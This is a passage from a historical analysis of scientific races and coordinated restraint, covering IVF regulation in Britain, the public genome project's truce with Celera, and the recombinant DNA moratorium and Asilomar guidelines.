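Edwards and Steptoe had no close rival when they chose to omit the primate studies, so fear of being scooped is unlikely to explain the choice. They proposed clinical work in February 1971 and began transfers that December, when the Melbourne group was only starting serious work. Shettles had claimed to fertilise human eggs in the 1950s but had never published convincing evidence. Edwards and Steptoe also turned down the Council's offer of a place in a London research hospital, which a team concerned above all with speed would probably have accepted.

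Conviction is a better explanation, though their motives changed over the years. Edwards originally wanted to understand genetic disease. After they met in 1968, Steptoe persuaded him that IVF could treat infertility, and letters from infertile couples then encouraged him to continue. According to Hopwood (2025), in *The ghostwriter and the test-tube baby*, the pair's 1980 autobiography simplifies this history because the poet Dannie Abse, who rewrote it for the publisher, turned Edwards's career into a lifelong quest to help the infertile. Abse met Edwards in 1979 and thought him "prepared to take risks that would make most doctors blink". Someone that willing to take risks might well have skipped the monkey studies even without a competitor.

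Patients' demand mattered because the work needed a steady supply of women willing to have operations. After the Council refused funding, these women were more important to the work than the Council was. Patients did not plan the research, so their demand does not explain why the team left out a particular check.

Rivalry is easier to see after the work succeeded. In 1978 Steptoe auctioned exclusive access to the Browns, and the *Daily Mail* won. He and Edwards reported the birth in *The Lancet* in two-thirds of a column with few details, and critics accused them of withholding information from other scientists. They first explained their methods in detail in January 1979, after the second birth, and did not publish the full papers until September 1980. Other clinics were already trying the procedure on patients but had to wait two years for a full description. Money and lack of time may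 account for some of the delay.

Some of this secrecy faded after the first births. American, British and Australian clinicians began meeting to compare data and methods, pioneers of the field told MDedge.

### From refusal to licence

The Council changed its mind after just two healthy babies had been born, and announced its support in its 1978/79 report, according to Medical Xpress (2010). By then it could no longer influence whether anyone would attempt IVF, and the remaining question was which limits should apply to everyone who did.

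In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for IVF and embryo research. Its *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) called for "public policy, rather than the individual conscience" to govern the new techniques. It recommended a licensing authority, set up by law, for both treatment and research, and proposed limiting experiments on human embryos to the first 14 days of development.

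Counting days is simple, so scientists and inspectors can easily agree on whether someone has broken the 14-day limit. For some thirty years, though, the limit hardly counted as shared restraint, because it did not slow the rivals. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to two weeks, and researchers did not reach 12 or 13 days until about 2016, as Johnson notes. The limit's long success is therefore weak evidence that scientists would respect one that held them back.

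Parliament took six years to act on the report. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. Clinics and researchers applied for licences, and members of the authority normally visited them before it made a decision, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Applying was voluntary, but clinics knew that a law was likely and that they risked looking disreputable when it passed if they had stayed outside the scheme.

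The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made the licence compulsory, even for privately funded work, and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to issue it. The UK government has called this the world's first such framework, although the Australian state of Victoria had passed its own IVF law in 1984. The Act allows research on embryos up to 14 days, and the law forbids transferring gene-edited embryos to a womb, as *Emerging ethical perspectives* explains. By mid-1992 the HFEA had refused licences to four of the 157 centres that applied, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992).

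Researchers could still leave the country or move to another institution, as events in Melbourne had shown. In 1982 the Victorian government asked Wood's team to stop using donated eggs until an inquiry reported. The team moved the work from a state hospital to a private one and continued. Ministers were dismayed and hurried the inquiry. After a restrictive law was passed in 1984, some of the leading researchers left the state.

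### How many embryos to transfer

Multiple pregnancy was the danger that did most to shape later rules, though the Council's referees had worried about a different one in 1971. Clinics often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy, which led to many twins and triplets. Multiple pregnancies carry higher risks of miscarriage, premature birth and stillbirth. In 1965, before he had fertilised a human egg, Edwards suggested transferring a single embryo to avoid this problem.

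If only one clinic had followed this advice, it would have looked worse than its competitors. In one early series of 763 patients, the pregnancy rate was 7.4 percent after transferring one embryo, 21.1 percent after two and 28.1 percent after three. Women who produced several embryos may have had better prospects anyway, which probably explains part of the difference, but couples comparing clinics would see only the success rates. A doctor who wanted fewer triplets therefore had good reason to support a limit for every clinic and to avoid adopting one alone.

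At least one clinic defied the voluntary system. The gynaecologist Ian Craft argued vehemently against limits on embryo numbers, and in 1987 his clinic briefly lost its licence for exceeding the limit of four eggs or embryos, according to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Craft, Ian Logan*. That biography says the HFEA withdrew the licence, but the HFEA did not yet exist, so it must have been the Voluntary Licensing Authority. No law required a licence, so losing it could not force the clinic to close, though it could embarrass Craft.

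The HFEA had more power and gradually required more of clinics. From March 2004 its code of practice allowed at most two eggs or embryos per treatment cycle for women under 40, and a clinic that broke its licence conditions could lose its licence, according to Hansard's record on fertility treatment. A policy limiting the proportion of each clinic's births that could be twins or more came into force in 2009. Professional bodies helped design it and published guidelines on meeting the targets, according to a joint statement on Bioscientifica (2013). The HFEA later wrote the policy into clinics' licences, and the target fell to 15 percent and then 10 percent.

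Mrs Justice Patterson's judgment in *Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre v The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* records that two clinics challenged this condition in court. The Independent's *Limits lifted on number of twins and triplets born through IVF* reports that Mohamed Taranissi, who led the challenge, said some patients who would benefit from two embryos, often older women or those whose earlier treatment had failed, were being told they could have only one. The High Court ruled for the clinics in 2013.

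The HFEA could have kept the condition for the other clinics, but it dropped it for all 83 because it thought it wrong to exempt only two, as Symons reports in *HFEA scraps single-embryo policy after court defeat*. In a piece for the Progress Educational Trust, the HFEA said that the other clinics had "continually called for there to be a level playing field". It also wanted to stop spending public money on the case. Two exemptions were therefore enough to end a binding rule whose purpose most of the profession agreed with.

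Jardine, the HFEA's chair, wrote in *Chair's letter* that she still expected every clinic to reach a multiple birth rate of 10 percent after the licence condition lapsed in January 2014. By 2017 the national rate was 10 percent, according to Affinity's *Update on Life Issues*. Clinics evidently did not need a licence condition to keep lowering their rates. Transferring one embryo at a time had also become easier by then, because a clinic could freeze a patient's spare embryos and use them later without collecting eggs again. Clinics may insist on equal treatment mainly when a limit would lose them patients.

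### Whether more caution would have cost births

IVF turned out to be largely safe for the children, and by 2018 it had produced more than 8 million of them, according to *The Evolving Concept of Poor-Prognosis for Women Undertaking IVF*. Supporters of Edwards and Steptoe can therefore argue that the Council was wrong and that waiting for primate studies would have done harm. Many couples would have become too old for treatment in the meantime. If delaying the start by a year had delayed all later growth by a year, the eventual loss would equal a year of births at today's rate, far more than the few babies born in the late 1970s.

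The delay might have been short, since the Melbourne team's first IVF baby was born in June 1980, less than two years after Louise Brown's birth. However, that team succeeded by using the natural cycle, as Edwards and Steptoe had, and might have taken longer without their example.

A good outcome does not prove that the team knew the risk was small when they took it. In 1971 Edwards had evidence from healthy rabbits and mice, but not from a species close to humans. The births of 1978 and 1979 settled little, because even if IVF had seriously harmed half of all the babies it produced, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the first two were both healthy. Only a careful count of many more children could rule out smaller dangers. Yet the Council, which had wanted evidence from monkeys before it would fund a single transfer, gave no support for following up IVF pregnancies when it reversed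 its policy, according to Medical Xpress.

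## Sharing the credit through a broker: the human genome

Edwards and Steptoe never had to come to terms with their competitors in Melbourne, but the two teams racing to read the human genome did so in the spring of 2000, after several failed attempts. They could not agree to pool their data, so they settled for finishing on the same day. Ari Patrinos, a government research manager whom both leaders trusted, arranged this at his house over beer and pizza.

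### Two ways to read DNA

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA within 15 years, on a budget of about $3 billion. Francis Collins led it from the NIH. The Department of Energy, which had first proposed the project because it wanted to understand radiation damage, ran a smaller part under Patrinos. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for work at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge.

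In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, which owned the maker of the sequencing machines in almost every genome laboratory, backed it with at least $300 million. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) describes the shock, anger and despair among the public project's leaders. John Sulston directed the Sanger Centre and was one of Celera's fiercest opponents, so his account is well informed but partisan.

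Sequencing machines could read only 500 to 1,000 letters of DNA at a time, so both sides had to break the DNA into fragments, read them and put them back in order. The public project first cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and mapped where each one belonged, then broke up and read the pieces one at a time. Celera skipped the map. It broke whole genomes at random into 26 million overlapping fragments and used computers to fit them together, according to the Los Angeles Times. This was faster, but riskier because about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, and a fragment from one of them may seem to fit in many places. A map at least shows which part of the genome a fragment came from.

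Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its data and to patent some of the genes it found. At first it promised to release data every three months and to seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. Sulston doubted that a company could sell data it was also giving away. In October 1999 Celera announced provisional patent applications on 6,500 genes, though it said it would pursue only a few hundred.

The public scientists wanted the sequence to be free for anyone to use. They also needed visible success, because Congress might stop paying for a project that a company was about to finish. Venter suggested that they leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead.

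Perkin-Elmer was likely to profit from the race. If Celera beat the public laboratories, it would own a valuable database, and if the laboratories tried to keep up, they would have to buy Perkin-Elmer's new machines at $300,000 each. "The day after we announced Celera, we set off an arms race," the company's chief executive, Tony White, said later.

### The rule that helped the rival

In February 1996, two years before Celera existed, the public project's scientists met in Bermuda and agreed to put new human sequence into public databases every day. Biologists were not used to this. The computational biologist David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that a successful investigator usually held on to data for as long as possible.

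*The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm and shared early data to check its quality and coordinate their work. Sulston and his American colleague Robert Waterston brought the practice to the human project. By 1996 they and others also hoped it would keep gene patents from hindering research.

These Bermuda Principles were a kind of shared restraint, although they reduced each laboratory's head start over the others more than its speed. Some scientists in the project feared that early release would spread poor data, and the rule conflicted with policies in Germany, France and Japan that encouraged commercial use. The rule prevailed partly because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together funded 90 percent of the project's human sequencing, required countries to accept it if they wanted to stay in the consortium.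 In an oral history published by NHGRI (2019), Patrinos said that nobody shares data willingly and that sharing "had to be dictated".

Celera had its own money, so the rule did not bind it. The company could download its rival's work, combine it with its own and sell the result, while keeping its own data for subscribers. It could also see how far the public project had got, while the project had to rely on Celera's press releases. In January 2000 Celera announced that it had 90 percent of the genome. Sulston reckoned that Celera's own fragments touched 81 percent, too thinly for anyone to assemble them, and that the other 9 percent came from the public databases. He complained that outsiders would think Celera had done nine times as much as the public project.

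Some of Sulston's colleagues wanted to protect the public data with a licence modelled on free software, which would have let anyone use the data and pass them on but not add new restrictions. This would have made the project's openness close to a conditional commitment, a promise that weakens if a rival does not keep to the same limit. The managers of the public databases objected that scientists had fought for years to keep such data free of all conditions, and the project dropped the idea. Sulston came to agree with them. Openness was the project's best argument, and it also hurt Celera, because each release made more of the sequence itself unpatentable.

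### A draft first

Patrinos thought the public project needed competition. His department's laboratories were doing little sequencing, much of it poor, because their scientists preferred research they could publish. He knew about Venter's plan before the announcement and encouraged it, hoping it would give the laboratories a "swift kick in the pants".

The largest public centres met in Houston in February 1999 to consider producing a "working draft" of the whole genome in little more than a year. A draft contains most of the letters, but in many separate pieces with gaps and errors. Finishing a sequence means closing the gaps and correcting the errors, which is slow. Waterston was reluctant because he feared that a draft would divert the project from its plan. The project had finished about 15 percent of the genome and could reach about half by the end of 2000 if it kept to that plan. Sulston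 supported the draft, partly to keep the sequence out of Celera's hands, and the centres adopted it. The new target was spring 2000, ahead of Celera's date of 2001.

Racing had lowered the quality of the first result, much as Hill and Stein found with protein structures. But the public scientists said openly that they were producing a draft and promised to finish it.

The faster schedule also strained relations within the project. The NIH gave $81.6 million to just three American centres, which surprised five others that had taken part in its pilot programmes. The foreign partners had not expected the new timetable either. André Rosenthal, who led a German laboratory, had risked his career to persuade his government to accept free data release. He complained that the announcement made partners like him look unnecessary.

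Celera lowered its standard too. It had planned to read each letter ten times on average, but in January 2000 it said it would stop at four and fill in the rest with public data. *Nature* concluded that Celera would need the public map, which the company had originally called unnecessary.

The two sides announced their success on 26 June 2000. According to Collins in the White House (2000) transcript, the public project had by then mapped pieces covering 97 percent of the genome and sequenced 85 percent of that, about half of it in finished or nearly finished form. President Clinton promised an almost error-free version within three years. The public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

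Even then, about 8 percent was missing, mostly long repeats that the technology of the time could not put in order. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first gapless human sequence in 2022, lacking only the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023.

### Talks that failed

The two sides had several chances to settle earlier. In 1999 Patrinos and his staff drafted a memorandum of understanding with Celera. He admitted that it meant little and hoped mainly that it would look good. Collins was willing to consider it and made changes. The plan ended after the British partners found out and were furious, and the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, berated Patrinos's staff at a meeting in Patrinos's absence.

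That October Eric Lander, who ran one of the largest American centres, approached Celera's scientific advisers about working together. He wanted to merge the two sets of data and publish jointly. The talks led to a meeting on 29 December, whose participants included White and Venter for Celera and Collins, Varmus and Waterston for the public project.

The main dispute was over who could sell the combined data. White wanted to bar other companies from using it commercially for three to five years, while Collins would consider a year at most. Celera also rejected joint authorship, wanted to control the joint database, and demanded that the public project stop producing data once the two sides together had enough for a complete draft. *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate* (Wade, 2000) reports that Richard Roberts, who chaired Celera's scientific board, blamed the lack of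 a "referee".

For two months Venter did not return Collins's calls. On 28 February 2000 the public side's negotiators sent him a confidential letter that listed their disagreements and gave him until 6 March to reply. The Wellcome Trust released it to the press the weekend before the deadline. Sulston had expected the letter to turn opinion against Celera, but the leak made his own side look underhand. Venter called it "a low-life thing to do", and Sulston told the BBC that Celera's use of public data was "a sort of con-job".

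A week or so later, Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, declared that researchers everywhere should have free access to the human sequence. A radio report wrongly said that the statement restricted patents, and biotechnology shares fell sharply. Celera's share price dropped from $189 to $149.25, according to TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000).

Norton Zinder, another of Celera's advisers, arranged one more meeting in March. He tried to exclude Collins, whom he partly blamed for the failure in December. By his account, the NIH then promised that Collins would attend but keep quiet, though the NIH's acting director did not remember this. Collins spoke, and the talks broke down again.

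### Four meetings in Rockville

Patrinos was friends with both men. He lived near Collins and often had breakfast with him, and on Sundays he and Venter walked Venter's dogs. He had once overruled his own reviewers to fund Venter's work on bacterial genomes. He had been asking Collins for some time to let him try to make peace. Collins wanted his centre directors to agree first, and Patrinos told him they never would. In late April Collins telephoned Patrinos and said they should try.

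The three men met alone on 7 May 2000 at Patrinos's house in Rockville, Maryland. The conversation was awkward until they had drunk some beer. Both guests felt that the press had treated them unfairly, and they got on better once they began talking about science. By the second meeting they were discussing terms. Two more meetings followed, and press staff joined the last one, a few days before the announcement.

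Almost nobody else knew about the talks. Collins was uneasy about hiding them from his colleagues, but he believed that Venter would not take part otherwise. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome rivals make up* reports that the two men shook hands and complimented each other at a cancer conference in early June. Sulston learned about the negotiations only around then.

The secrecy kept out the people most likely to object, and some of them resented it. Patrinos thought the Wellcome Trust felt betrayed and may have tried to sabotage the deal until the last moment. On the day, Sulston and his colleagues were annoyed that Blair's speech mentioned Celera but not the Sanger Centre.

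### What the truce settled

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A joint event, with neither side claiming to have won | Whose sequence was better |
| Publication | Both to publish at the same time, later in 2000 | The journal and the exact date |
| Criticism | Both to stop attacking each other in public | What would happen once each could inspect the other's work |
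| Data | Celera to open its data to academic scientists on publication | Use by other companies; a shared database |
| Patents | Only on genes whose function someone understood | How many Celera would seek |
| Later work | A conference to compare methods and results | Whether to interpret the genome together |

The Los Angeles Times reported that White House staff had instructions to say "cooperation" and "coordination" but never "collaboration". The wording was accurate, since the teams did not merge or share any further work. At the White House (2000) press briefing, Venter admitted that they had not decided where or when to publish.

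Celera and the public project had hoped to publish in the same issue of one journal, probably *Science*. But *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper while letting the company keep its data on its own website, and the public project took its paper to *Nature*. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*, the disagreement over access to the data caused the split. Both papers came out in February 2001, several months late.

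The two sides resumed their dispute when they published. Celera called its sequence more complete, and Sulston replied that the company could not have produced it without the public data. The two sides had exchanged papers shortly before publication, and Sulston was surprised to find Celera's version "overall no better" than the free one. In June 2000 most journalists had thought Celera was ahead, but they had not seen its data. Celera's human data became public in 2005, and Open Access News' *More on the public release of Celera's genome data* (2005) marked the release with an article on the triumph of open science.

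### Why May succeeded where March had failed

Patrinos thinks the tie may have been his idea. But Zinder told Wade that Venter had offered the same deal in March, though the NIH denied it. If Zinder was right, Patrinos's achievement was to find a setting in which the two men could accept terms already offered. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, who was discussing publication with both sides, also thought the facts had changed little but relations had become more cordial.

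The setting probably mattered, because Patrinos could talk to each man alone and keep what he heard to himself. He also kept out the advisers on both sides, who in his view wanted to fight on until only one team was left. But he had known both men in 1999, when his memorandum failed, so a trusted broker was not enough. He also wasn't neutral, since he ran part of the public project and feared it would end in embarrassment. A *Nature* editorial, *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020), credits Lander as a second broker, but Lander's approach had led to the disastrous meeting in December.

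Political pressure had grown by the spring. Clinton sent his science adviser a note that read "Fix it…make these guys work together", and Sulston thought the White House feared that the quarrel would hurt Vice-President Al Gore in that year's election. Patrinos insists that nobody instructed him. He says that his acting boss promised support when told of the plan, and that he informed the department's under secretary only near the end. That may be true, but Collins had been under pressure from the president and from other NIH institutes for months before he made his call, and a political statement had just cut the value of Venter's company. This pressure helps explain why Collins and Venter wanted to end the quarrel and why the result was a ceremony with two heads of government. It explains less about the terms, which required neither side to give up much.

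In December the two sides were trying to merge their data, but they could not agree on who would own the result and who could sell it. By May Celera had finished reading its fragments and the public project was close to finishing its draft. It was too late to pool their work, so they no longer had to settle that question and had little left to give up.

Each side could also claim success on its own terms. Celera had shown that its method worked, and the public project had a draft that scientists could search for genes. Wade pointed out that each had reasons to avoid celebrating alone. Celera hoped to sell data to university scientists, and a lone victory might have put off the many who sympathised with the public project. The public project might have had to wait until 2003 to declare its own victory.

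Being close to the end was probably the most important condition, because it changed what the rivals had to agree on. But it does not easily explain why talks failed in March and succeeded in May, since both sides were near the end both times. Patrinos and the fall in Celera's shares better explain the difference.

In March, Celera had also kept its promise to release the fruit fly genome, which it had sequenced with the academic biologist Gerald Rubin. Patrinos told TIME that Rubin had reassured everyone about Venter. Sulston was less impressed, recalling that a notice restricting use of the fly data had appeared on a public database and that Rubin had to step in to have it removed.

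### A publicity settlement

Salon's *The great gene race* (2000) dismissed the White House event as a staged picture of two scientists finishing together when Venter had really won. Sulston thought Venter had won nothing, but he conceded that neither team was ready, writing, "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" Officials chose 26 June because Clinton and Blair were both free that day.

The truce even caused some haste. Jim Kent, a graduate student at Santa Cruz, wrote the program that assembled the public sequence, working so furiously that he had to ice his wrists at night. He first ran it on the whole sequence on 22 June. Celera completed its first assembly on 25 June, the night before the ceremony, according to *The Meaning of the Life Script*. Nobody slowed down or added a check because of the agreement. In Hill and Stein's model, equal credit removes the reason to rush, but these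 teams agreed to share the credit only when the work was almost over.

The best defence of the truce is that it may have protected the three years of gap-closing that followed. If Celera had declared victory alone, Congress might have seen no point in paying for that work. In 1998 the US government had faced calls to stop funding the public project for the same reason, and Sulston later called its survival "a near thing". After a shared finish, Collins could describe the draft as a milestone and carry on. Sulston also noticed that people talked less about the race and more about what the sequence was for.

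This defence holds only if the public project was in real danger by 2000, which is doubtful. Its funding had risen since Celera appeared, and Patrinos did not believe the US government would have let a company defeat it. The agreement did make Celera open its data to academic scientists, but Venter had promised public release since 1998.

The public laboratories had already accepted a stricter limit in Bermuda. They kept releasing their data daily for the rest of the race, even though their rival was using it to compete with them.

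## Pausing before anyone is close to winning: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Molecular biologists acted much earlier in their race than the leaders of the genome race, who reached an agreement when both had almost finished. In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to defer certain recombinant DNA experiments. The gene-splicing technique was about a year old, and nobody had yet used it to copy a mammalian gene.

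A pause is easier to accept when no one is close to winning. If the prize is years away, a common halt hardly changes anyone's chance of finishing first, and a rival who cheats for a few weeks gains little. Near the end, those few weeks could decide the race. Early on, scientists also can't tell which team a pause would favour, and they have little unfinished work to lose. But they know very little about the danger, and may stop harmless work or give up something they could not have done anyway.

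### The 1974 letter

Paul Berg had dropped his tumour virus experiment after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him in 1971. Berg's student Janet Mertz had described the plan on a course there. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the experiment would have put its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had hybrid viruses that many laboratories wanted, and he was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the hazard and took precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran Cold Spring Harbor at the time and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH later made recipients sign a memorandum, but several did not keep to it, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the NIH during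 the later controversy, so he knew the events well and had a stake in how people judged them.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford could splice DNA from different sources. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who called a small meeting in April 1974.

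The result was a letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as the insulin researchers later did. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any of these risks. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so the pause had an expected end.

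Boyer and Cohen, who had the biggest lead in the technique, both signed the letter and so agreed to wait. Some others gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama was already constructing plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy) of a kind the letter covered. He wrote a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop and sent out hundreds of copies. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was annoyed, partly because *Nature* had left out a word and so seemed to announce a ban on his long-standing research.

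Most molecular biologists had plenty of other work during the pause. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes how methods for reading DNA and for building genes from chemicals advanced while scientists waited. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who later joined the race for insulin, shared a Nobel Prize for one of the reading methods. Stern calls the wait a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the two years include the time the NIH took to write its rules. The voluntary pause lasted seven months and covered only part of the field.

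Cook-Deegan knew of no violation during those months when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission in 1997. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret experiment could have escaped notice. The priority rule probably discouraged violations, because scientists could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have revealed that they had done it.

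### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and replace it with graded precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) has as its main principle that containment should match the estimated risk. The organisers described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, changed their clothes, showered on leaving and filtered or burned the exhaust air.

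Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted a second kind of barrier, which was to use weakened bacteria and plasmids that would die or stop spreading outside the laboratory. This was attractive because it let work resume without an air lock in every building. One group stayed up that night and designed a safer virus by morning. The participants also agreed to give safer strains to anyone who wanted them, so no team could gain an advantage by keeping them to itself.

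The rules were to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. The conference still deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The scientists did not agree easily. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained how an injured worker might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to show they could settle the matter themselves.

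The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the participants had one morning to discuss it. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, but they included Cohen and Watson, two of the eleven who had asked for the pause.

### Rules with grants behind them

Within a day or so, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines of June 1976 specified which laboratories and plasmids scientists could use for each type of experiment, and the NIH had to certify a new plasmid before anyone used it. The lead scientist had to report problems in writing.

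The guidelines were not law, so a company spending its own money could legally ignore them, though Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers mostly followed them too. But the NIH was willing to suspend grants. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had openly called the dangers imaginary, and in late 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months, until investigators concluded that he had obeyed the safety rules.

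### San Francisco's uncertified plasmid

Insulin was an obvious prize because diabetics depended on supplies from animals, and bacteria carrying the human gene might make it cheaply. Three groups led the race. William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran one in San Francisco, Gilbert ran another at Harvard, and the third worked for Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson.

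The San Francisco group began with the rat gene and wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid designed by Boyer's laboratory. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's committee approved it, subject to more data. Boyer phoned a colleague from Miami with the news, and the colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory. Ullrich started work without realising that the NIH's director still had to certify the plasmid. The committee met only quarterly, and the office that handled such questions was badly short of staff. Peter Seeburg, who was working on a growth hormone gene in the same laboratory, made the same mistake.

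Ullrich and others learned the truth on 4 February. They made no new bacteria with the plasmid after that, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March, and by then they knew they had the insulin gene. Rutter then telephoned the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, and later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and on 9 May the group sent *Science* a paper that described the work as done with pMB9. At a press conference two weeks later, Rutter and Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene and did not mention the breach.

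A *Science* reporter, Nicholas Wade, revealed it that September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. But in 1995, a federal judge in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the published results came from the uncertified plasmid. Goodman had approached Lilly and Genentech in March 1977, and his notes of a call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved." In letters that month, he and Rutter had told each other that they were keeping the copied DNA.

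That finding relied heavily on expert testimony from Gilbert, a former rival. But Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches between the two sets of results was very unlikely to be due to chance. In 1997, an appeals court overturned the penalty for misconduct because the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent, but it did not clear the scientists of breaking the guidelines.

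The experiment put nobody in danger. By May 1977 tests had shown that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available, and the NIH certified it in July. The rule delayed a safer tool and let scientists use a worse one first. Cook-Deegan accepts that the original mistake was honest, and that seems right. The later conduct is more worrying, because the scientists kept going when they knew the rule, their leaders avoided a formal report, and a senior NIH official went along. Congress was considering laws on recombinant DNA that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to stricter ones. The NIH could therefore have lost control of the field through failures in the system it was policing.

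### Harvard's month in England

The rules were much stricter for natural human genes than for rat genes. Copying the insulin gene from human tissue required the highest level of containment, which hardly any laboratories outside the military had. Gilbert's group had produced rat insulin in bacteria by the summer of 1978. To work on the human gene, they went to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare research centre, with support from Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised.

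In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes flying over with a whole laboratory packed as a kit and renting a car. The group worked there for a month, showering on the way in and out, with gas masks ready in case of an alarm. They failed, and Chira (1978) reported in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* that a trace of dried rat DNA on the equipment had contaminated the human material, so the scientists ended up with the rat gene they already had.

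She also wrote that they had chosen Britain for its less stringent regulations, which would make the trip an exit. But Gilbert's description suggests that the group went abroad largely to comply. They worked under very heavy containment, which few places at home offered. Ullrich's trip that summer looks more like an exit. Lilly, which now funded his work, sent him to one of its sites in France, where Stern says the containment rules were slightly looser. His materials became contaminated on the way, and he failed too.

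Working abroad did not always put a scientist beyond the reach of American rules. In July 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university's review committee was still considering a similar plan. The committee rejected that plan the day after he finished. The American rules on recombinant DNA covered any molecules made with federal money, and his university's agreement with the government covered his research on people wherever he did it. He resigned as head of his department, and the NIH ended several of his grants.

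### Genentech's synthetic gene

Genentech avoided the problem by using genes that Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, built from chemicals they could buy. The NIH had refused them a grant to make the gene for somatostatin, a human hormone simpler than insulin, so Genentech paid. By August 1977 they and Boyer's laboratory had bacteria producing somatostatin. They then used the same approach for insulin.

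According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic genes. Genentech's scientists needed only minimal precautions and worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. They obtained human insulin from bacteria in the late summer of 1978, around the time Gilbert's group was at Porton Down.

The lighter treatment had a scientific basis. One of the main fears at Asilomar was that a random piece of mammalian DNA might contain a hidden virus, and a gene that chemists had assembled letter by letter could not contain one. But the *Summary Statement* also classed as toxic any substance that might disturb the metabolism of a person whose gut bacteria made it. Insulin could plausibly do that whether its gene was natural or synthetic, so the exemption was probably too broad by the standards of the time.

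The rules thus slowed the three teams unequally and favoured Genentech, whose method they did not cover. A team following the rules for human tissue had to go overseas to do an experiment that Genentech could do near San Francisco. But the rules do not fully explain why Genentech won. Stern argues that the university teams preferred natural genes because they could learn more biology from them, while the company wanted only a product.

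### Who was not at Asilomar

Critics have objected since 1975 that scientists at Asilomar were protecting their right to regulate themselves. During the conference, a group called Science for the People distributed an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Some of the people who wrote the letter were molecular biologists. The participants did not formally discuss it.

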